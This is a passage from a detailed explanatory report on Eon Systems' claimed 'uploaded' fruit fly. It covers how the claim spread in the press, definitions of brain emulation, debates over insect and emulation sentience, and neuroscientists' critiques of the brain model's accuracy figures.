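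311 Institute's *Researchers put a simulated fly brain in a simulated fly body* (2026) is even closer to Tangermann's article. It opens with his first sentence, repeats his sentence about 95% accuracy almost word for word and copies his misspelling of Wissner-Gross as "Weissner-Gross". It is dated 22 February, which cannot be correct because Eon released the video about two weeks later. Someone who found the 95% claim on all these sites might think that several journalists had confirmed it, but it probably goes back to one sentence in a co-founder's essay.

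### The ghost and the machine

Wissner-Gross ended his essay with two sentences that spread more widely than the rest of it: "The ghost is no longer in the machine. The machine is becoming the ghost." The philosopher Gilbert Ryle coined the phrase "the ghost in the machine" in 1949 to mock the idea that the mind is a separate thing inside the body. Wissner-Gross's version suggests that a computer is turning into a mind, which the demonstration did not test.

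Clark copied the lines to a mailing list on 8 March. A week later Futurism used them as its subheading, in quotation marks but without attribution. The article attributed them to a co-founder of the company only at the end.

The sentences just before them also spread. There, Wissner-Gross called the fly a copy of a biological brain and not an animation. That description is roughly accurate about the brain model but misleading about the movement, which depends on the ready-made controller.

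On 11 March, Nemitz presented much the same lines as his own, without quotation marks, and called the fly "a real copy". Wright quoted Wissner-Gross but cut words from the sentence about the copied brain, including "running in simulation". He then wrote that, as Wissner-Gross suggested, the fly was "not a mere simulation but a digital twin in the truest possible sense".

Shiu used "digital twin" as a more modest term than "upload", whereas Wright had used it to mean something more than a simulation. Shiu told The Transmitter that the fly was "not a full blown copy" and that he might prefer to call it a digital twin or an embodied model.

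### Whether Eon misled people

Critics blamed the company more than the journalists. A reviewer of *The digital sphinx*, a paper about connecting a worm's wiring to a simulated fly body, wrote that the paper's main purpose was to dispel "grandiose claims" that Eon had made in the mainstream press. Kenneth Hayworth, a neuroscientist and president of the Brain Preservation Foundation, called the video misleading.

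Aurelia Song, who helped found Eon and now advises it, answered Hayworth in an online discussion about brain preservation. She said she respected him greatly, but that he was judging a one-line post as if it were a scientific paper. She blamed much of the confusion on the usual cycle of science hype and the way people use X. She called the fly a "partial upload" rather than a full one, and said the brain model steers the body much as a person steers a video game character.

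A critic in the same discussion had looked into Eon's statements and disagreed with her about the cause. The critic thought Andregg and Wissner-Gross had mostly avoided outright falsehoods, but that much of what they wrote was misleading in ways they could have predicted. The critic found the 2024 paper and the technical account fair, and thought Song's defence would work if Eon had published nothing else. The critic judged the company's homepage most harshly, concluding that its claim that the fly had no hand-coded behaviours was basically false.

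The main complaint was about the word "uploaded". Song is right that nobody should expect a full method in a post on X, but Andregg could have avoided the word in a post of almost the same length. "We gave a fly brain model a body" is only six characters longer than "We've uploaded a fruit fly". Wissner-Gross wrote a whole essay, so he had room to be precise. Hart later gave Andregg two chances to withdraw the claim. Andregg kept it, though he conceded that the fly "isn't a perfect replica" and said that there are different levels of upload.

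A better defence is that Andregg's thread did contain caveats. Its first post mentions a "simple neuron model" and a simulated body, so an attentive reader should have realised that this was not a complete copy of an animal. Later posts note that the body was not scanned and that the model lacks plasticity. Cointelegraph reported both limits, so other journalists could have too.

The thread also left out that existing software coordinated the legs, that the team had set some of the links between brain and body by hand, and that the flickering brain beside the fly had little to do with its behaviour, all of which readers needed to know. Andregg followed his caveats by calling the fly "a real uploaded animal", implying that the caveats did not change the conclusion. Anyone who shared only the first post passed on the claim without the caveats.

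The technical account filled most of these gaps two days later. Preserving Hope argues that this was not enough because a candid blog post few people read does not undo a headline millions saw. Eon could have posted a correction on X, where the claim had spread, but Andregg was still defending his wording to Hart after the technical account came out.

Eon itself introduced the word "upload", attached an accuracy score to the embodied fly and suggested that a copied brain controlled all its behaviour. Journalists added references to the Matrix, the phrase "AI algorithm" and the claim that the fly moves exactly like a living one. Those who wrote after 10 March could have read the technical account, but Futurism and Gizmodo show little sign of having used it.

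Some of the exaggeration was deliberate, at least in tone. Shiu told The Transmitter that the company partly intended to present the work as "really exciting and cool and not science fiction". This also raised doubts about people close to Eon. Song also runs Nectome, a company that plans to preserve people's brains after death, and she defended the fly in a discussion about that service. One participant said that the fly announcement had seemed exaggerated and worried that Nectome's claims might be too. When asked whether Song's explanation had helped, a participant replied "not that much" and still did not understand what the experiment had been.

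## Whether the fly was uploaded, and whether it could feel anything

Most people arguing over Eon's fly agree that the company connected a simplified brain model to a simulated body. They disagree about how much of an animal a program must reproduce to count as an upload. Researchers had published definitions before the video came out, and these settle part of the argument.

### Model, simulation, emulation and upload

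A model is any representation of a system that people use to explain or predict some of what it does. Simulations and emulations are both models.

Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) distinguish simulation from emulation in their roadmap, *Whole Brain Emulation*. They define a simulation as only having to match a system's outward results, while an emulation must also reproduce the internal causes, at some chosen level of detail.

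They gave a mathematical version too. A system has an internal state *x*. One rule, *f*, works out the next state from the current state and the input *I*. Another rule, *g*, turns the state into an output *O*:

```
x(t+1) = f(I, x(t))
O(t)   = g(x(t))
```

A second system, with state *X* and rules *F* and *G*, simulates the first if it starts in nearly the same state, receives the same inputs, stays close to the original and gives nearly the same outputs. It emulates the first only if *F* is the same rule as *f*, apart from a one-to-one relabelling of the states. Matching outputs are not enough, because a well-chosen *G* can produce them from the wrong internal workings. In Eon's fly, the ready-made walking software is part of *G*.

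Nobody could emulate a brain under the strict version of the test. Sandberg and Bostrom thought brain activity was very probably chaotic, so a copy with a tiny error in its starting state would soon drift away from the original. They suggested a softer test, in which the copy's errors only need to be smaller than the brain's own random noise, so that the copy does something the original might have done.

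They used "uploading" as an informal name for whole-brain emulation, which they described as scanning a particular brain in detail and turning it into software that behaves in essentially the same way. Even the informal term therefore implied a specific original brain.

### The minimum conditions for an emulation

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues) adopted the 2008 distinction and illustrated it with a diary. A language model trained on someone's diary can imitate the writer's style and opinions. If a user asks it about a childhood memory that is not in the diary, it will probably invent one. An emulation of the writer's brain would retrieve the memory or report that it was missing.

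Philip Shiu, Eon's head of engineering, is one of the report's five authors, so the definitions are partly his work. He declared that he holds equity in Eon. The definitions came out five months before the video.

The authors also set a minimum standard, which they call a "minimal brain emulation". They summarised it in the web version, *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025). The 2024 brain model that Eon used comes close to meeting it:

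| Minimum condition | The 2024 brain model |
|---|---|
| Covers approximately all neurons | 127,400 of the 139,255 in the later map, or 91.5% |
| Follows an accurate wiring map at the level of synapses | Largely yes, with synapse counts standing in for measured strengths |
| Includes different types of cell | Barely: neurons differ only in their connections and in whether they excite or inhibit |
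| Uses at least point neurons, which treat each cell as a single unit without a shape | Yes |
| Runs at the timescale on which neurons fire | Yes |

Whether the model covers a "whole brain" depends on the version of the report. The model meets the full text's threshold of 90% of the neurons, but not the web version's threshold of 95% of the neurons across 95% of the brain's volume. If Eon has since moved the model to the later map, it would meet both thresholds for neuron count.

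The condition on cell types is harder to meet. On the report's scale, a model that only distinguishes excitatory from inhibitory neurons is one step above a model with no cell types.

The 2024 model is therefore a borderline case, and calling it a rough whole-brain emulation is not absurd. But the standard is generous, since the web summary's conditions do not include learning or the chemicals that change how whole circuits respond. Zanichelli and colleagues also stress that a model can meet the minimum and still be inaccurate. They measure faithfulness, meaning how well the model's predictions match a real brain, separately.

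### From the weather to the fly

Sandberg and Bostrom's idea of scale separation helps explain why a weather forecast is a simulation, while a program that runs old console games is an emulator. Some systems have a level below which the details can be ignored. In a computer, the logic of the chips does not depend on the exact path of every electric current, so an emulator can copy the logic and leave out the currents. Turbulent fluids such as the atmosphere have no such level, and small disturbances grow into large ones.

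Brain emulation is possible only if brains are like the console in this respect. The 2024 model treats neuron firing as the logic and leaves out most of the chemistry as detail, which may or may not be right. Sandberg and Bostrom listed eleven levels of detail, from high-level descriptions of thinking down to quantum physics. Models like this one belong on level 4. In an informal poll at their workshop, most participants expected human brain emulation to need a level between 4 and 6, so the fly model is at the simple end of that range.

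They also ranked what an emulation might achieve. The lowest rungs are a list of the brain's parts, a complete scan and a database that combines them. None of these counts as an emulation, though all are useful. The main rungs above them are:

| Level | What it requires | Eon's fly |
|---|---|---|
| Functional brain emulation | A substantial range of the basic activity typical of the species, such as a waking or sleeping state | Some responses to taste and touch, but no activity without input |
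| Species-generic emulation | The full range of typical behaviour and learning | No: a handful of behaviours and no learning |
| Individual emulation | Activity more like one particular brain's than any other's, with most of its memories and skills | No evidence |
| Mind emulation | The same kind of subjective experience as the original | Unknown |
| Personal identity emulation | A continuation of the original mind | No evidence |

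Eon's fly ranks above the database level and is, at best, partway to a functional emulation. An upload, meaning a copy of a particular individual, would have to meet the standard in the third row.

### Whether uploading comes in degrees

Andregg's main defence was that there are different levels of upload. He told The Verge (*No, this is not a fly uploaded to a computer*) that the fly was a kind of minimum viable product, the startup term for a basic first version that will be improved later.

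He argues, roughly, that uploading comes in degrees and that the fly is a real uploaded animal because it has reached one of the lower degrees.

The claim about degrees is reasonable, since Sandberg and Bostrom ranked their levels, and Zanichelli and colleagues scored models on several separate scales. It is also fair to call the fly some progress toward an upload, because its brain model includes most of the neurons in a real brain and reproduces some of their responses.

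But the conclusion does not follow, because something can come in degrees and still have a minimum, as the roadmap's lowest levels show. The word "real" also drops the qualification that the argument depends on. If the fly is an upload only to a low degree, Aurelia Song's term "partial upload" is the accurate description.

Ariel Zeleznikow-Johnston, writing in the Preserving Hope newsletter, objected to the term "partial upload" as well. He argued that if using wiring data makes a model a partial upload, then the 2024 brain model was already one before Eon gave it a body. The same would be true of the separate model of the fly's visual system and any other neuroscience model that uses a map of connections. The term would then be too broad for researchers to describe what they are trying to build.

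Song could reply that a partial upload must cover nearly a whole brain, which would exclude the visual model and most others. But the 2024 model would still qualify, so Shiu and his academic colleagues would have made the first partial upload of a fly, and Eon's contribution in 2026 would have been the body.

Zeleznikow-Johnston also compared uploading a fly to uploading a photograph. The file on the computer is the photograph, he wrote, and nobody describes a rough sketch as a partly uploaded photo. The comparison is less damaging to Andregg than it looks, because people do call a small, blurry file an uploaded photo. But even a blurry file comes from one particular photograph, and it would be hard to show that Eon's fly comes from one particular fly.

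Shiu suggested the terms "digital twin" and "embodied model" to The Transmitter, both of which avoid the word "upload". "Digital twin" doesn't quite fit, because engineers usually use it for a model of one specific machine, such as a jet engine, that they keep updating with measurements from the real one, and Eon's fly has no living counterpart to measure. "Embodied model" is the better term because it describes what Eon built and implies nothing about an original animal.

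### Which fly it would be

The virtual fly combines data from several animals. The brain's wiring comes from one female, the body's shape from an X-ray scan of another fly, and the steps from a recording of a fly walking. The Verge asked which organism Eon could claim to have uploaded, given that mixture.

If asked which fly it had uploaded, Eon could best answer that it was the female whose brain FlyWire mapped, because an animal's identity probably depends more on its brain than on its legs. But little in the demonstration is specific to her. Mineault points out that fly brains are highly stereotyped, meaning that their wiring is similar from one fly to the next. A model built from another female's brain map would therefore behave much like this one, and a viewer could not tell from the video which map Eon had used.

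A critic in the online discussion where Song defended Eon proposed a more convincing test. Researchers would teach a living fly one of the most sophisticated things a fly can learn, then upload it and see whether the copy could do it too. This resembles Sandberg and Bostrom's standard for an individual emulation, under which people who know a particular animal should be able to recognise it in the copy.

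Suppose Eon passed that test and then ran the program twice. Both copies would have the fly's memories and habits, so both would be uploads in the sense of reproducing an individual. But they could not both be the original fly. If they were, they would also be the same animal as each other, yet they would stop being alike as soon as one found sugar and the other did not. The Verge article raises the same puzzle with 10,000 copies.

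One answer is that neither copy is the original, and uploading makes a new animal with an old one's memories. Another is that both copies continue the original, even though neither is identical to it. Sandberg and Bostrom allowed for the second answer in their highest level, which covers either the same person or a "surviving continuer". They did not try to settle the matter, and counted it among the philosophical criteria that are hard to turn into a test.

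Whether an upload is the same individual or a copy matters little for a fly, but for the people Eon eventually hopes to upload, it could determine whether the procedure saves their lives or replaces them. Andregg wrote in his thread that a successful upload "should feel like you", but a copy could feel that way whether or not the original person had survived. A scientist quoted by MIT's McGovern Institute warned that people might give up their health or their agency for a digital model that is not really them.

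Two philosophers objected to the word "animal". Jonathan Birch of the London School of Economics told The Verge that nobody should ever say "uploaded animal", because emulating a brain leaves out the rest of the animal. That objection would apply even to a perfect copy of the brain. Tom McClelland of the University of Cambridge was slightly more generous, saying that "at best they've uploaded some of the fly's mind", and with it some of the fly.

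Sandberg and Bostrom assumed that an emulation would need the brain and only some parts of the body. But they were asking what it takes to produce accurate behaviour, so even if they were right, a copy of the brain might not count as an animal. Birch's objection is stronger if "animal" means the whole organism. McClelland's is closer to how people think about uploading themselves, since most would not mind if some of their organs were left out.

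### The claim that the fly is conscious

In his thread, Andregg wrote that nobody knows what the fly's experience is. He was less cautious when The Verge asked whether he stood by the announcement. "This fly is conscious in a limited sense," he said, "it can smell, see, taste, etc." He presented this as the view of the research group and its academic collaborators.

His reason is weak, because detecting something is different from experiencing it. A smoke alarm detects smoke, and human eyes register light too dim for the person to notice. When Eon's fly "tastes" sugar, a piece of code makes certain model neurons fire. What it "sees" has little effect on what it does. Eon Systems wrote that smell "can similarly be implemented" but that the fly in the video finds its food by taste.

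The claim needs better support than that. It could still be true if living flies have experiences, if a faithful copy of a fly's brain would have them too, and if Eon's model is faithful enough.

After the announcement, Braathen, a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum, reasoned that because Eon had "fully copied the brain of the fly", the copy should in theory feel pleasure and pain. Another contributor leaned towards agreeing but became much less confident after reading Eon's technical account, which undermined the premise that the copy was complete.

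### Whether living flies feel

In *The Edge of Sentience*, Birch (2024) examines the evidence on insects. He uses "sentience" to mean the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad, such as pleasure and pain. This is narrower than consciousness, which also covers neutral experiences such as seeing a colour.

Fruit fly larvae have nerve cells that respond to damaging heat. Birch gives this little weight, since an animal can react to damage without feeling pain. He finds it more telling that flies show something like moods. In a typical experiment, an animal learns that one cue, such as green, means reward and another, such as blue, means punishment. The experimenters then show it a colour in between. Stressed animals are less likely to risk responding to it, as if they expected punishment. Researchers have found this effect repeatedly in bees and fruit flies.

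Flies can also learn to connect two events separated by a gap in time. In humans, this kind of learning seems to be linked to awareness. Dhruv Grover and colleagues showed it in fruit flies in 2022 using visual cues, and found that a distraction during the gap disrupts the learning. This suggests that the flies have to hold the first event in mind. However, nobody has yet shown that insects learn to time their response precisely, as mammals do in these experiments.

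Another argument is based on brain structure. Andrew Barron and Colin Klein argue that a region of the insect brain called the central complex does a similar job to the vertebrate midbrain, tracking the body as it moves through space and weighing the animal's needs against each other. Some theories hold that this is enough for simple feelings. The argument only works if feelings depend on the general type of computation rather than the biological details.

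None of this proves that flies feel anything. Elizabeth Paul and colleagues have suggested that finding these mood-like effects even in invertebrates raises doubts about whether the effects involve conscious feelings. Birch accepts that the evidence is inconclusive but calls adult insects "sentience candidates". He means that there is a realistic possibility that they are sentient, that ignoring it would be irresponsible, and that there is enough evidence to design precautions.

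### Whether a faithful copy would feel

Birch also argues that if someone emulated an insect's brain neuron by neuron and gave it a real or virtual body, people should treat the emulation as a sentience candidate if it showed the same behaviour that makes the living insect one.

He relies on the possibility that computational functionalism is true. This is the view that anything that carries out the right computations has the corresponding experiences, whatever it is made of. Its supporters disagree about whether the computations must reproduce what happens inside each neuron or only the general kind of processing.

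Other philosophers think the biological properties of nervous systems probably matter in their own right to whether something can feel. If so, a program on an ordinary computer might behave exactly like a fly and feel nothing. No test of behaviour could settle this, because both sides expect the same behaviour.

In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast, Birch said that a living fly is more likely to be sentient than its emulation, but that the emulation would still be a candidate for sentience. This seems right, because the emulation has only the parts of the fly that its makers thought worth copying, and they may have left out biology that matters for sentience.

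### Whether Eon's fly is close enough

Based on what Eon has published, its fly does not meet Birch's condition. The behaviour that makes living flies candidates for sentience includes changes of mood, attention, and learning to link events separated by a gap in time. Eon's fly has no plasticity, so it cannot learn, and Eon's team acknowledged that internal states such as hunger and arousal are largely missing.

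The model fly's lack of internal states counts heavily against its feeling anything. The theory behind Barron and Klein's argument links feeling to a system that weighs an animal's needs. The brain model presumably includes the wiring of the central complex, because the map covers the whole brain, although Eon's technical account does not mention that region. But the model fly does not get hungry or tired, so that wiring has few needs to weigh.

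The fly's lifelike movements are not good evidence of feeling either, because the software that controls its legs copies real flies. Birch warns that a machine can show the outward signs of feeling because it has copied them from creatures that feel. He imagines virtual insects that evolve in a computer without ever encountering a real one. If they began to tend their wounds, he would take that seriously, because they could not be imitating anything.

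"Virtual fly brains are not conscious," Mineault wrote in September 2026. He was responding to a newer wave of virtual flies, some of which played video games, and to worries that people were torturing them. He objected that most of the demonstrations whose code he could find did not run a full loop from the senses to movement. That is a good reason to doubt claims about those flies, but it does not rule out consciousness in every virtual fly brain. He is probably right about Eon's fly, though the evidence better supports calling consciousness very unlikely than ruling it out.

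### The case for precautions

Even a low probability that an emulated fly can suffer can justify some care, particularly when anyone can copy the program. If one emulated fly could suffer, 10,000 copies could suffer 10,000 times as much, and an experimenter might run them without considering this. Birch fears that people will dismiss the possibility of suffering because the animal is virtual, as many have long dismissed it in living insects.

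The philosopher Thomas Metzinger has called for a worldwide ban until 2050 on research that aims to create artificial experience or knowingly risks doing so. Birch thinks this may go too far. He told 80,000 Hours that outlawing attempts at brain emulation would be a mistake, because emulated brains could one day replace clearly sentient animals in experiments.

He instead proposes requiring a licence for any company that is trying to create artificial sentience candidates, or whose work carries even a small risk of creating them. The company would have to justify the work to an independent panel, disclose how many candidates it was creating, and immediately publish any behaviour that counts as a sign of sentience in animals. He also argues that the rules should be in place before the technology is, because laws change slowly. Eon would probably need a licence already because it plans to emulate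 a mouse, even if its current fly feels nothing.

Caution also has risks. Birch worries that if people wrongly attribute feelings to machines, they may neglect animals that do feel. If he is right, Andregg's unsupported statement that the fly is conscious could do some harm, although his view that developers owe a duty of care to what they create is close to Birch's.

Andregg promised the fly a rich environment, but that would do little for the present model, which cannot remember its surroundings and barely responds to what it sees. The need for care would grow if Eon added learning, hunger and other internal states. Those additions would improve the emulation and also make it more like living flies, which Birch already regards as sentience candidates.

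## What neuroscientists said was missing

Eon's fly lacks hunger and learning, and neuroscientists soon pointed out other gaps. Their two main complaints were that the brain model leaves out much of the biology that shapes a living fly's behaviour, and that Eon had published almost no evidence that its fly behaves like a living one.

### Who objected

Most of the critics who spoke up had some connection to Eon or to the research behind its fly.

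| Critic | Field | Tie to Eon or to the work it used |
|---|---|---|
| Kenneth Hayworth | Brain preservation and fly neuroscience | Private adviser to Eon |
| Alexander Bates | Fly neurobiology, Harvard Medical School | Co-author of the 2024 brain model |
| Shahab Bakhtiari | Systems neuroscience and AI, University of Montreal | None known |
| Aran Nayebi | Machine learning, Carnegie Mellon University | None known |
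| Srinivas Turaga | Models of neural circuits, Janelia Research Campus | Co-author of the visual model |
| An anonymous forum commenter | Doctorate in a laboratory studying how flies control movement | Colleagues co-wrote papers that Eon used |

According to Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* (2026), Hayworth wrote that his "most important (unheeded) advice" to the company was not to claim without very good evidence that it had uploaded a fly. Robin Hanson, another Eon adviser, reposted the comment.

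In a longer statement, Hayworth explained what such evidence would involve. Researchers have the wiring and an estimate of which neurotransmitter each type of cell uses. Most of all, he wrote, they lack a catalogue of how each type of neuron and synapse behaves, electrically and chemically. Dozens of experiments are filling it in, but he expects the work to take many years, possibly decades. In his view, no one could truthfully publish a paper announcing an uploaded fly until that work is done. The video with such a paper might look much like Eon's, but all of the 100,000 or more simulated neurons would behave as they do in a real fly. Hayworth accused Eon of trying "to steal that future victory" in order to raise money.

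Hayworth objected to Eon claiming a result that nobody has achieved, and the same complaint would apply to a university. Some readers found his criticism petty, since scientists publish their work for others to use, but he did not object to Eon using published research.

Bates and Bakhtiari were more concerned with what Eon had not published. Bates told The Verge (*No, this is not a fly uploaded to a computer*) that the company had "under-delivered". He wanted it to explain its whole approach and compare the fly's behaviour with real data, using "clearly defined metrics". Bakhtiari said Eon's technical account added useful context but came late. He would have expected a report with the software, code and simulation environments, so that other scientists could reproduce the work.

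Nayebi criticised the brain model itself. He told the same reporter that Eon was "not even close" to capturing the full brain, because it had the connections between cells but not their strengths or the neurotransmitters. He was right that the model's connection strengths are not measurements. He was slightly too harsh about the neurotransmitters, since the model does use predictions of them, though only to decide which neurons excite and which inhibit.

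Turaga's criticism applied to connectome models in general, which would include his own. He told The Transmitter that these models do not capture the biophysical properties of neurons, which determine how a cell turns its inputs into output, or the pools of neurotransmitters that alter how neurons communicate. Jakob Macke, who worked with him on the visual model, told Medical Xpress (2024) that there is "a big gap between the static snapshot of the connectome" and the activity of a living brain. Their team tried to narrow this gap by training the model's unknown values on a task. They acknowledged in a post on Machine Learning for Science (2024) that the model still leaves out neuromodulation and glial cells, the brain's supporting cells.

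The forum commenter thought Eon had done "almost nothing new" compared with the published research. They also pointed out that the brain map still contains errors and that the nerve cord map was unfinished. The male fly map that Januszewski and Jain described in September has since covered the cord.

### The missing biology

The 2024 model lacks data on the strength of individual synapses and infers strength from synapse counts alone. In a living brain, a connection with fewer synapses could be the stronger one, because synapses differ in how much neurotransmitter they release and how strongly the receiving cell reacts. With the wrong strengths, even a correctly wired model might fail to respond to a taste that a fly would respond to, or turn too sharply. The model also lacks gap junctions, which pass electrical signals directly between neurons, because the microscope images do not show them.

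Neurons differ from one another too. Some fly neurons pass on signals that rise and fall smoothly instead of firing pulses, but the model makes them fire like all the others. Some living neurons are active without stimulation, whereas every neuron in the model is silent until a signal arrives.

That silence caused at least one wrong prediction, as Shiu and colleagues explained. Activating a type of neuron called Phantom made living flies extend their proboscis, but it had no such effect in the model. Phantom appears to inhibit another inhibitory neuron, Scapula, which in turn inhibits a neuron that drives feeding. In a living fly, activating Phantom probably silences Scapula and so releases the feeding neuron. In the model, Scapula is already silent, so inhibiting it changes nothing.

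Neuromodulators are chemicals that change how neurons respond to other signals, often across whole groups of cells. Hormones released elsewhere in the body can have similar effects. The model includes neither, and the team suspected that this was why it was wrong about another cell type, Usnea. Living flies need Usnea to start feeding on sugar, but silencing it in the model made no such difference. To test their suspicion, the team suppressed a gene that Usnea would need to make neuropeptides, a common kind of neuromodulator. This had the same effect on the flies as silencing Usnea, which suggests that the neuron acts through a chemical that the wiring map does not show.

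### A hungry fly and a fed fly

Hunger shows how these omissions affect behaviour. A hungry fly that steps on sugar will usually extend its proboscis and eat, but one that has just eaten may walk on, even though the sugar and the wiring of its brain are the same.

Shiu, who was first author on the 2024 brain model and now works at Eon, had already studied how hunger affects feeding. In *Taste quality and hunger interactions in a feeding sensorimotor circuit*, Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2022) traced the route from the taste neurons to the proboscis and showed that taste and hunger together regulate whether a fly starts to eat. Hunger acts mainly on the sugar-sensing neurons, and on some of the neurons they signal to.

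In *Closed-loop optogenetic activation of peripheral or central neurons*, Musso, Junca and colleagues (2019) built a device that uses light to activate chosen neurons in a fly whenever it touches food. Hunger changed how the flies behaved in the device, even though the light was driving the neurons directly. This suggests that hunger does more than change how well a fly detects sugar.

In Eon's fly, sugar makes the taste neurons fire at rates the team chose, and Eon has described no mechanism that would make the fly full. The team could imitate a full fly by lowering those rates, but then they would be deciding when the fly is hungry. Lowering the rates would also leave out whatever effects hunger has further along the circuit.

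Shiu and colleagues kept their flies without food or water before several of the experiments used to test the 2024 model, so those results describe hungry or thirsty animals. It is unclear how well the model would predict the behaviour of a fly that has just eaten.

Hunger changes a fly's responses over hours, and learning can change them for much longer. A living fly can learn, for example, to avoid a smell that came with an electric shock. Eon's model has no plasticity, which means the strengths of its connections never change. Its fly would respond to its hundredth encounter with something as it did to the first, apart from random variation in when its neurons fire.

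### Where the 91% and 95% came from

Bates complained that Eon's technical account did not explain the 91% figure. He co-wrote the paper the figure comes from, so he was presumably objecting that Eon's readers could not tell what it measured.

The largest experiment behind the figure tested 106 types of neuron in the brain's main feeding region. Shiu and colleagues bred flies in which a single type of neuron carried a light-sensitive channel, so that red light would activate it. For each type, they shone the light on ten flies and watched whether the flies lifted the rostrum, the segment of the proboscis that the motor neuron MN9 controls. The experimenters did not know which type they were testing. In the model, they made the same neurons fire 50 times a second and counted any MN9 firing as a prediction that the rostrum would lift.

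| | Living flies lifted the rostrum | Living flies did not |
|---|---|---|
| Model predicted a lift | 10 | 1 |
| Model predicted no lift | 4 | 91 |

The 95% combines 10 correct "yes" predictions and 91 correct "no" predictions. But only 14 of the 106 types made the flies lift the rostrum, so answering "no" every time would have been right for the other 92, or 87%.

The model's successes are more impressive if we count only the types it picked as triggers for feeding. Ten of those 11 were real triggers, while a random choice of 11 would have found one or two. But the model missed four of the 14 real triggers. The score also depends on how fast the simulated neurons fire. When they fired 200 times a second, the model made five more false predictions of a lift.

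Of the 164 predictions behind the 91%, 58 came from other tests, and the model was right about roughly 49 of those. They include these:

| Prediction | How the team checked it | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Ten known feeding cell types respond to sugar | Earlier experiments on living flies | 10 of 10 |
| Each of those types can trigger feeding by itself | Earlier experiments that activated them | 8 of 10 |
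| Which types a fly needs in order to feed on sugar | Earlier experiments that silenced them | 3 of the 5 needed |
| Whether silencing a type reduces the response to water | New experiments that silenced 11 types with light | 9 of 11 |

The model's most striking success involved a group of taste neurons called Ir94e. Earlier work had suggested that they attract flies to low concentrations of salt. The model predicted that activating them would suppress feeding, though not completely if the sugar was strong. When the team activated the neurons in living flies, the flies were less likely to extend their proboscis to weak sugar but still responded to a solution 20 times as concentrated, as predicted. Activating bitter-sensing neurons stopped the response to both solutions, which the model had also predicted.

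### Why the figures do not measure the embodied fly

Shiu and colleagues tested their model on feeding and grooming. They did not test how a fly walks, how sharply it turns, or how it finds its way to food, which is most of what Eon's fly does in the video. Other researchers have used the model to identify neurons that make a fly stop walking, but they did not measure how a simulated fly moves.

Most of the predictions are also yes-or-no, such as whether a neuron responds to sugar. Eon's code uses the firing rates themselves, converting those of a few neurons into speed and steering. Shiu and colleagues, who built the model, advised against relying on its absolute firing rates because they are "unlikely to be accurate". They preferred to compare broad differences between conditions.

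Giving the model a body also means that one error can lead to another. In the 2024 experiments, a wrong prediction had no effect on the next one, but an embodied fly that turns the wrong way ends up somewhere else and senses different things. If a fly made the right choice 91% of the time and each choice were independent, it would get ten in a row right only about 39% of the time. Real errors would not be independent, and a fly can correct some of them, but the example shows why a score for single predictions is a poor guide to a whole episode of behaviour.

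The ready-made controllers can also hide errors. The Carboncopies Foundation compared the body model to a filter that smooths out bad signals from the brain model. If a badly timed command still produces a normal step, a viewer cannot see the error.

To score the embodied fly, Eon would need recordings of living flies in a similar arena. According to the forum commenter, biologists have plenty of data on flies' decisions but much less on their leg movements, and even where the data exist, it is unclear how to judge a simulated fly against them. That makes a full comparison difficult, but Eon could have compared simpler things, such as how long the flies groom, how often they pause and what paths they take to food.

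The Carboncopies foundation wants the model's neurons to fire in the same patterns and rhythms as a living fly's, both during a task and at rest, and would not consider matching movements enough. One example it gives is the fly's internal compass, a ring of neurons in which a peak of activity moves round as the fly turns. This seems a reasonable test, since other researchers have already reproduced the compass with a similar simple neuron model. The test at rest would be harder to pass, because none of the 2024 model's neurons fire without input, while a living fly's brain remains active.

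### How far Eon agreed with its critics

Eon Systems had already conceded most of the missing biology in its technical account. The team wrote that hunger, arousal, mating, egg-laying and recent experience all change how living flies respond, and that the neuron model leaves out the varied channels and branches of real cells. They expected to need more measurements of working neurons, and probably learning as well, to reproduce a broad range of behaviour. Hayworth, who objected to the announcement, could have agreed with nearly all of this.

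Andregg was less consistent about the neuron model. In his thread, he said the result showed how much information lies in the brain's architecture "rather than the neuron model", which he called great news for full emulation. But Mindplex reported that, when asked how long it would take to model a human brain, he said scanning was a known engineering problem and "the biggest uncertainty is the neuron modeling part". That uncertainty is close to what Hayworth and Turaga said was missing.

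A stronger reply is that such a simple model might have predicted nothing. Aurelia Song argued that if a simulation built from the wiring had behaved nothing like a real animal, she would have been more inclined to think that brains depend on subtle chemical details that the microscope does not capture. The simulation did reproduce some behaviour, which she took as weak evidence that brains will be fairly easy to simulate. Sebastian Seung, a Princeton neuroscientist who worked on FlyWire, told The Transmitter that papers of this kind mark the start of "an entirely new field".

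The Ir94e result supports them, because the model predicted something biologists did not know. But the evidence comes from the 2024 experiments, and the video adds little to it. It also comes from short circuits, with only three layers of neurons between the taste neurons and the motor neurons of the proboscis. The wiring may therefore matter more there than in behaviour that depends on memory or mood. Shiu and colleagues themselves expected the model to do badly on circuits with a lot of constant inhibition or neuromodulation.

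A reviewer of *The digital sphinx* doubted that simply adding detail to a model would produce more insight, and cited the Blue Brain project, a large effort to simulate brain tissue in detail, as a failure that researchers should learn from. The reviewer also wrote that it is generally unclear which biological quantities researchers should measure, and how precisely. Hayworth's catalogue would help, but some of it may turn out to be unnecessary.

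### Whether brains tolerate an imprecise copy

A commenter in an online discussion of the fly thought the critics were asking for too much precision. An artificial neural network often still works after engineers remove many of its connections, round off its numbers or add noise. The commenter reasoned that brains should be at least as tolerant, because they evolved to work in noisier conditions than computers do. The commenter accepted that every cell matters in an animal with a hundred neurons, but expected neurons to be more interchangeable in a brain with 100,000.

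Another participant answered that rounding and noise produce mostly independent errors, which tend to cancel out. Suppose a neuron receives 100 equal inputs, and each is wrong by about 20% in a random direction. The total will typically be wrong by about 2%, because inputs that are too strong offset those that are too weak. But if every input is 20% too strong, the total is too, however many inputs there are.

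Missing biology tends to cause the second kind of error. Leaving out a neuromodulator affects every neuron that responds to it, in the same way each time. The participant cited LSD, a tiny amount of which can transform how a whole brain behaves.

The first commenter replied that LSD also has clear effects on small groups of neurons in a dish, so researchers could catch errors like this with small experiments before simulating a whole brain. That is a fair point, and Shiu and colleagues found the problems with Phantom and Usnea in much the same way.

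Their tests of the model's settings support both sides, because the model tolerated wrong connection strengths fairly well but not a wrong assumption about what a common neurotransmitter does. With all the connections 30% weaker or stronger, accuracy fell only from 91% to 85% or 88%. Making inhibition 50% weaker or stronger relative to excitation had a similarly small effect. But when they treated glutamate as exciting neurons instead of inhibiting them, the rate of false predictions in the light experiment rose from 1% to 16%, or from one to about 15 of the 92 cell types that do nothing.

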